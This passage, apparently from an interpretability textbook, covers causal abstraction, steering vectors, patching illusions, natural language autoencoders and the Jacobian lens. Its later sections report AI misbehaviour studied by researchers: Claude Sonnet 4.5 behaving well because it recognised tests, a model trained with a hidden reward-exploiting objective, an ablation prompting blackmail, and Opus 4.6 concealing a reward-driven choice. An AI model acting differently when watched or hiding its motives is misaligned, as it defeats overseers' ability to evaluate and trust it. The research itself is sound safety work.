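The totals also depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many of the 45,543 explanations may therefore differ only in whether they include some redundant neuron. The two algorithms for XOR differ more seriously, because they involve different intermediate computations.

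### Alignment maps that fit anything

Méloux and colleagues matched variables with whole neurons, and DAS allows only rotations of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction requires neither restriction. An alignment map could be any transformation of that space, including a nonlinear one, as long as it can be undone exactly.

The circuit that copies d₂ illustrates what such a map can do. With the ordinary alignment, it had an IIA of 50% for the first comparison. A new variable, e, is true when d₁ and d₂ are equal. The final answer is "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. Whether or not the first pair matches, e indicates whether the second pair does.

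The new alignment uses d₁ for the first comparison and e for the second. Swapping the first comparison means copying d₁ from the source, keeping e fixed, and recalculating d₂ as whether d₁ and e are equal. For the base AABB and the source ABCC, d₁ becomes false, e stays true, and d₂ becomes false. The circuit then outputs "false", which matches the algorithm. IIA is now 100%, although the circuit hasn't changed and nothing in it reads d₁. The swap works because the alignment itself carries out the last step of the algorithm and writes the result into d₂.

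Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs, as one can with pieces of text.
2. No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
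3. At every layer, there are activations that would make the network produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The second assumption guarantees that the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value each variable of the algorithm should have. It stores that value in one coordinate and everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map converts these coordinates back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations always exist.

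The theorem covers swaps between values that real inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second one, if we ignore numerical rounding. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs.

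Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network to see whether such maps can be learned. They tested it on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough map, IIA reached 100% in models of every size while their weights were still random.

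A model with random weights can't do the task, so it also fails the theorem's fifth assumption. But its activations still differ from one sentence to another, so the alignment map can detect the order of the names and set activations that happen to produce the right name. The map has learned the task, and the language model only carries the map's result to the output.

Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers in a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the two comparisons were easy to find early on and harder to find later. When the map was the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

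In practice, one candidate algorithm for hierarchical equality fitted poorly. It copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, and its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small for this case, since further tests suggested that the activations identified the first object.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding how flexible the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables should be. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. There is no agreed way to choose a level of flexibility between these extremes, and researchers face the same problem when they design probes.

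### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. Later layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found linear variables in language models, for tasks including arithmetic and factual recall. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable in a non-linear form.

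Sutter and colleagues' results give this response some support. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map stayed low at first and rose as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout. The linear results therefore reflect something about the model. But linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may add some ability the model lacks.

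Linear maps would also miss some real structure. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored the symbols in "onion" representations, in which an activation's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore prefer to leave linearity out of the definition of causal abstraction and to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

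Restricting the maps also doesn't guarantee a single answer. The 159 perfect mappings for XOR used whole neurons, which is a stricter limit than allowing rotations.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another response is to require the alignment to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this kind of generalization is the main reason to attribute an algorithm to anything. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, the two-comparison algorithm at best describes how the child handles shapes and faces.

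This requirement does rule out some of the misleading maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA on the test sentences was low. The perfect scores for random models came from new sentences that reused names from training. Setting examples aside at random is therefore not enough. The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in some way that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the choice of names.

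Huang and colleagues' results show that variables found with linear maps can pass a demanding version of this test. The three-step rule for the Mary sentence does less well, because it fails when both names appear twice. Testing on new inputs can expose this kind of gap, but an algorithm that passes may not be the only one that fits, since another may make the same predictions on every input tried so far.

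### Grouping equivalent explanations

If many explanations fit a network, some may be versions of the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two models work the same way, without having to describe how they work.

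They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a model's own variants are always closer. It is 1 if they are closer only half the time, because the two models then can't be told apart this way.

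The first test used six transformers programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and the other two counted duplicates. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. On the indirect object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

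The method could save a lot of work if an explanation of a small model also holds for a larger one. But it depends on having found the right circuit, because the variants are supposed to change only what lies outside it. It also can't correct a mistaken explanation, since two models can be equivalent even when nobody knows how either works. Nobody has yet applied the method to the XOR network to find out how many of its 45,543 readings are distinct.

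### Accepting several explanations

Two different explanations can both be true of the same network. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that compares the first pair and then does everything else in one step. Any network that implements the two-comparison algorithm also implements this one, because it is the same algorithm with one variable left out.

Some pairs of explanations give conflicting intermediate steps, but it may still be reasonable to keep both. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. For predicting or controlling a network, any explanation that works reliably is enough. For understanding how the network works, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of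 the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since a rival might need only one more neuron.

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any map from physical states to computational states is allowed, the claim that an object carries out a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough for neural networks, because the unrestricted maps meet it too.

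Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because each map gives real control over the network's output, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help.

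The distinction matters for the circuit that copies d₂, where flipping d₁ has no effect on the output. This seems to refute the claim that the circuit uses the first comparison. With the new alignment, however, flipping d₁ also flips e. Under the two-comparison algorithm, both comparisons have then changed, so the answer should stay the same, and it does. The algorithm passes the test only because the alignment represents a change to one unused unit as two changes that cancel out.

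## Steering a model and explaining it

Researchers also intervene on activations to change what a model does. This steering can work without an algorithm, an alignment map or any account of how the model normally produces the behaviour. Successful steering therefore doesn't by itself explain the behaviour, although people often treat it as an explanation. For example, pushing the activations along some direction might make a model flatter its users even if a different mechanism normally causes the flattery.

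### Finding a direction and using it

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one of the traits covered in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). To find a direction for it, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, save the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

w = (mean activation, sycophantic responses) − (mean activation, other responses).

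This is the difference of means. Suppose the two means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that w = (2, 0), and let u = (1, 0) be the same direction with length 1. There are three common ways to use it:

| Operation | New activation | Result for h = (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, with strength α = 1.5 | h + αw | (4, 4) |
| Clamping to the value c = 3 | h + (c − h·u)u | (3, 4) |
| Projecting out | h − (h·u)u | (0, 4) |

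Adding shifts every activation by the same amount, while clamping sets them all to the same value along the direction. A negative α suppresses the trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using this to undo unwanted effects of fine-tuning.

There are other ways to choose w. One can use the weights of a probe, or the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder feature with a suitable label. One can also start with any vector and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

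loss = −log P(desired response, with w added to the activations).

Unlike the other methods, this one chooses w by its effect on the output, which matters later.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that was full of the concept but ignored the instruction scored zero. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this. The success of prompting shows that one can control a behaviour without identifying any internal part that produces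 it.

### From control to cause

In *Persona vectors*, the researchers take successful steering to show a "cause-and-effect relation" between the vectors they inject and the model's character. That is correct for the injected vectors. To conclude that the direction also produces the trait when nobody is steering, one needs several premises:

1. Adding w makes the responses more sycophantic.
2. The change depends on this direction, and another vector of the same size would not have the same effect.
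3. In ordinary runs, the activations vary along w, and lie further along it when the response is going to be sycophantic.
4. Later layers use this natural variation, so removing it would make the responses less sycophantic.
5. Steering works through the same later steps as the natural variation does.

Adding the vector and watching the output tests only the first premise. Suppose a network computes y = a + 3b, and b is 0 on every input. Adding 1 to b raises y by 3, while adding 1 to a raises it by 1, so b is the better unit for steering. But b causes none of the differences between the network's ordinary outputs.

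### Directions that decode well but steer badly

A direction can also fail to steer even though the model uses the concept it represents. Let s be +1 for a sycophantic response and −1 for any other, let n be unrelated noise, and let the activation be (s + n, n). A probe can recover s perfectly with the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise. But if later layers add the two numbers, adding (1, −1) to the activation doesn't change their sum. The difference of means is (2, 0), because the noise averages out, and adding that to the activation raises the sum by 2.

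In real models, a direction that separates activations well can also steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes attempts to steer how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resolves conflicting instructions. The direction that separated the activations best, a variant of the difference of means, raised the behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised the score to 0.530. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), researchers identified the directions with the most influence on later layers, then restricted their probes to those. The restricted probes steered much better than unrestricted ones, often about as well as the difference of means, and were still largely as good at detecting concepts.

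Ordinary probe weights sometimes steer a model well too. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used them to make a small Qwen model acknowledge what a user had shared without offering feedback, when that was what the user wanted. The share of suitable replies rose from 65% to 98% as the steering strength increased, but the text became incoherent at even higher strength.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that the separation between a dataset's positive and negative activations strongly predicts how well steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering also works better when the activation differences within pairs of examples point in similar directions. These studies compared datasets using vectors built in the same way, whereas the Llama experiment compared several directions for the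 same conflicts. Good separation can therefore indicate which behaviours are easy to steer, but not necessarily which direction to use. *Signatures of Steerability* also leaves open whether the model itself uses the separation.

Steering might succeed without the model's usual mechanism because a vector can directly change the scores of output words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out that the model's final steps are approximately linear, so much of a vector's effect comes from what it adds to these scores. A "sycophancy" vector could raise the scores of words like "great" and "absolutely" even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce flattery.

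### Activations outside the normal range

Steering can also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when each coordinate of the activation stays within its usual range. Suppose a class of activations fills a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They found unnatural activations in practice with mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

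Such activations are harmless if what is unusual about them doesn't affect the later layers, but they are a problem if they activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The intervention can then produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them.

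On a "he" or "she" choice task, DAS was trained with pathways that drove individual neurons outside their usual range, and 81 to 100% of its successes got more than half of their effect from those pathways. Distance from normal activations did not help identify these cases, which were often closer to normal than the genuine successes. A better test was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. The test was unreliable when each neuron stayed in its usual range and only the combination was unnatural.

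Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways show that optimisation tends to find such pathways when they exist, but not how common they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% in one subject–verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the genuine direction in that test.

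### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier shown how patching a single direction can activate such a pathway. In their example, a network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first hidden value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5, along one direction at a time:

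| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes it to 5, exactly as patching h₃ does. The two runs have the values 1/√2 and 5/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). This difference comes entirely from the disconnected unit, but the patch adds half of the change to the dormant unit, which doubles it on the way to the output.

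An MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, its 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP for which of the two names comes first in the indirect object task. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything above 100% reverses it on average:

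| What they patched | Reduction | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, so this layer doesn't normally carry the position signal to the output. The direction learned in this layer still had a large effect, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without the corresponding part, and further experiments supported its role in the model.

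### Editing a fact where patching did not find it

The illusion may also explain a puzzle about changing facts in a model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to locate the layers that recall a fact, then edited the weights there to change it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that such edits can also work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be, so the place where a model recalls a fact is a poor guide to where one can change it.

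These edits add a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights:

W_new = W + c kᵀ.

The edit adds c × (k·u) to the MLP's output, where u is the vector of the MLP's neuron activations on a prompt. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit can do approximately what patching along a direction v does. Patching adds some multiple of Wv to the output, so one can set c to that multiple and choose k so that k·u is 1 on prompts about the fact and close to 0 on others. If the patch works through a dormant pathway, so does the edit, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

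Other studies from 2023 found that editing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend a French phrasebook to visitors. Such failures would be expected if the edit added a new answer without changing what the model normally uses to recall the location, but an incomplete edit in the right place could also cause them.

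### The reply, and a different test

Several developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the supposedly genuine direction in the three-unit network. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ is an illusion too.

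The calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. With the vector rescaled to length 1, patching gives 5, but the same test on the "illusory" direction also gives 5. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden values swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that it is real in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

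Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. They regard reversing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the preference for a name can fall by 50% when its probability only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible, but GPT-2 small's average logit difference here is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without reversing the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments on facts is stronger, because each direction came from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the other fact's answer, and would probably not work on a third fact.

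Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, joined Makelov and colleagues as an author of the 2024 conference version of their paper. The two sides still differ over what a confirmed case would mean. Wu and colleagues would treat it as an interesting discovery about causal structure latent in the network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a comparison that doesn't depend on settling this. They patch the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning and so shows what the network itself passes on. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, the effects along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ are 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

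A method that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the final activation to change the predicted word from "great" to "terrible". The direction shifted the log odds between the two words three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

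Inside the network, the directions trained for larger effects also changed the output at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. These changes were mostly small and worked largely through attention. A difference of means, however, should have about the same effect as copying the whole activation when the examples differ along a single direction. This is reassuring for persona vectors, but Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps between inputs, not steering.

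### Evidence that would close the gap

Each of the missing premises suggests a test:

| Test | What it checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add random vectors of the same length at the same layer | The effect is specific to this direction | A dormant pathway would also pass |
| Measure unsteered activations along w | The direction varies with the trait, over the range that steering uses | Later layers may ignore the variation |
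| Project w out | The trait normally depends on it | Backups can hide a real cause, and removal can damage something else |
| Copy the whole activation, and compare which later parts change | The network normally sends this signal through this place | Only part of the signal may concern the trait |
| Use new kinds of prompt | The result is not limited to the original examples | Other prompts may still behave differently |

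Random vectors are a weak control if they point in directions along which the activations hardly vary. A fairer control is the difference between the mean activations of two random groups of the prompts, scaled to the same length as w.

Refusal passes more of these tests than most behaviours. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that makes a model refuse when they add it to the activations, and refuse less often when they remove it from the weights. Together, these results are stronger evidence that refusal normally depends on the direction than the first result alone, but they don't show whether both changes work through the same later steps.

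New prompts matter because the direction for a trait may vary. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that researchers got different vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, when they prompted the model with different personas. These differences corresponded to differences in how steering worked. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore be less useful for explaining or steering the model when it adopts another persona.

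### Whether success on a task is enough

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge their work mainly by objective tasks related to safety. Their main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

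The team's experience supports the argument. In 2024 it spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing them on specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but found that they mostly didn't.

Critics reply that researchers can't tell from a method's success on one task when it will succeed elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues argue that specifying this requires causal inference, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers compete on a metric, work that improves understanding tends to lose out. The DeepMind team accepts part of the criticism. It warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark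 by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. It also counts testing a prediction from an explanation as a valid task.

The Sonnet example also depends on an explanation. Treating the 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test assumes that subtracting the direction puts the model in a similar state. If the subtraction also weakened the model's restraint in some other way, the estimate would be too high, and if some recognition remained, it could be too low. If the aim is only to expose possible failures for people to investigate, the 8% is useful even if the assumption is wrong.

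Success on a task is therefore a reasonable standard when researchers can test a method under the conditions where they will use it. It is a weaker standard when the method must work in conditions they can't test. Causal explanations may help in those cases, as they did when Huang and colleagues predicted a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

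## Attributing behaviour to concepts that people can name

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests, and one explanation was that it knew it was in a test. For this to be right, the network must have represented something at the time, "this is a test" must be the right name for it, and the model must have behaved differently because of it. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
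|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | One can read it from the activations at that moment | The reading may be about something else, or the model may not use it |
| The label is right | The label predicts when the activation occurs, even among similar cases | The concept may have had no effect |
| It made the difference | Removing or changing it changes the behaviour | The concept may have the wrong name |

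Intervening on a direction can change a model's behaviour even when the direction's label is wrong. If ablating a direction makes a model attempt blackmail, the direction influences that behaviour whether it represents tests, fiction or doubts about who wrote the emails.

### How researchers label features

Researchers who start with a concept can build a direction for it from contrasting prompts, so the label comes first. Those who start with a learned feature or a neuron have to name it afterwards. There are too many features for people to read, so language models usually do the work:

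1. Collect the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a short description.
3. Have another model use the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

A high score in step 3 may only mean that the comparison was easy. Suppose a feature that responds only to the *Titanic* is labelled "ships". A judge uses the label to separate 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 random ones. If one of the random passages mentions another ship, the judge makes one mistake and scores 99.5%. If the random passages were replaced with 100 passages about other ships, the judge would accept all 200 and score 50%.

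These descriptions also leave out what a feature does to the output, as in the case of the "John" neuron.

A label can score well even on a network with random weights, which is one way to get explanations like those in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Such a network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature trained on those activations may be active whenever the text contains "ship". The label "ship" would then correctly describe when the feature is active, although the network does nothing useful with the information.

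### Natural language autoencoders

Descriptions of features are limited to whatever features the researchers have found. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a model to describe a whole activation in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

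1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Give the verbaliser a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with a rescaled copy of h in place of one token's input vector. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It produces an estimate ĥ without seeing h.
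4. Adjust both parts to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser produces words, which gradients can't pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover h more accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

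Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs. If the reconstructor reverses the swap, the error is zero even though every description is wrong. The descriptions don't have to make sense either. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled words while the FVE kept rising.

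To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, then trained both parts on the resulting summaries before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a penalty limited how far the verbaliser drifted. The readable style therefore comes largely from the initial training, which may also introduce biases because the verbaliser starts by imitating another model's guesses.

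Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the exact wording doesn't seem to carry a hidden code between the two parts. However, a code that swaps "cat" and "dog" could pass this test, since a paraphrase of "dog" still means dog.

A substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the input text were false, and this share stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to use for checking individual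 claims. People can check claims about the input by reading it, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's internal processing.

Editing a description is a better test of its meaning. The researchers change some words, run the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In the cat and dog example, changing "dog" to "cat" would push the model towards dogs, so the edit can reveal an error that the reconstruction score misses.

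When the method was tried on Claude Opus 4.6 with the rhyming couplet about the rabbit, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making similar changes to related words changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is weak evidence about planning, because adding anything related to mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

Another experiment avoided this problem by reversing the supposed reason for an answer without naming the new answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. This supports both the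 label and the claim that the labelled concept affected the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method labels activations with single words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find the words that an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

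J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t on the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, norm is the model's usual normalisation, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the readout.

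Suppose the stream has two dimensions. A middle layer stores "fake" in the second entry, later layers move it to the first, and W_U reads "fake" from the first. J_ℓ swaps the two entries, turning h = (0, 2) into (2, 0), so "fake" gets a score of 2 before normalisation. The older logit lens applies W_U directly to h, which gives "fake" a score of 0. The logit lens works well near the end of a network but is less reliable in earlier layers.

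Because the lens uses derivatives of the output, it has a causal basis that an ordinary probe lacks. But it averages those derivatives over other prompts, so a word in the readout may not have affected the output on the prompt being studied.

Each word also has a direction, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Across categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials.

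They then took a fuller representation of each concept from the model's activations when it was about to discuss that concept, and split this into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some of this advantage arises because the lens is defined to select directions for their effect on words. Still, the result shows that most of a concept's representation may have little effect on what the model says about it.

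A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the lens readout. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage about past events, it used the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same passage.

The readout has other limits. It can name only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words fit together, for example whether "fake" describes an email or the whole situation. It is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic later developed an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and learns how to combine them, which in practice mostly means discarding groups that give poor readouts.

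### When a concept is present but may not be the reason

Both methods have been useful on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. This version learned about a made-up study of the biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's responses during training. It also learned to exploit these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, without telling the user.

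"Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout at the start of this model's responses, but not in that of a comparison model without the objective. Both words also appeared when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", where the objective had no obvious way to affect the answer. The readout can therefore reveal that a model has the objective without showing that the objective produced a particular response.

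The right label also depends on how general an explanation one wants. Automated investigators using sparse autoencoders on the same model found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes. Using NLAs, they found descriptions that tied the behaviour to known biases of reward models, even without access to the training data. Both labels could be right for the same recipe. However, the NLA started as a copy of the model being investigated, so its weights already contained some information about the made-up study. It might have added this information to a description in response to a cue in the activation.

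The point at which a concept appears can help to distinguish a motive from a related thought. In tests of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong result, and the model gave the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. In one test, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had arrived, probably because the system prompt described tool calls as private. In a similar test, the tool returned 492 instead of 491, and the NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted this as the model noticing the mismatch, not planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported another explanation, in which the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and this influenced its output more than the tool's result did.

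### Whether Claude behaved well because it recognised a test

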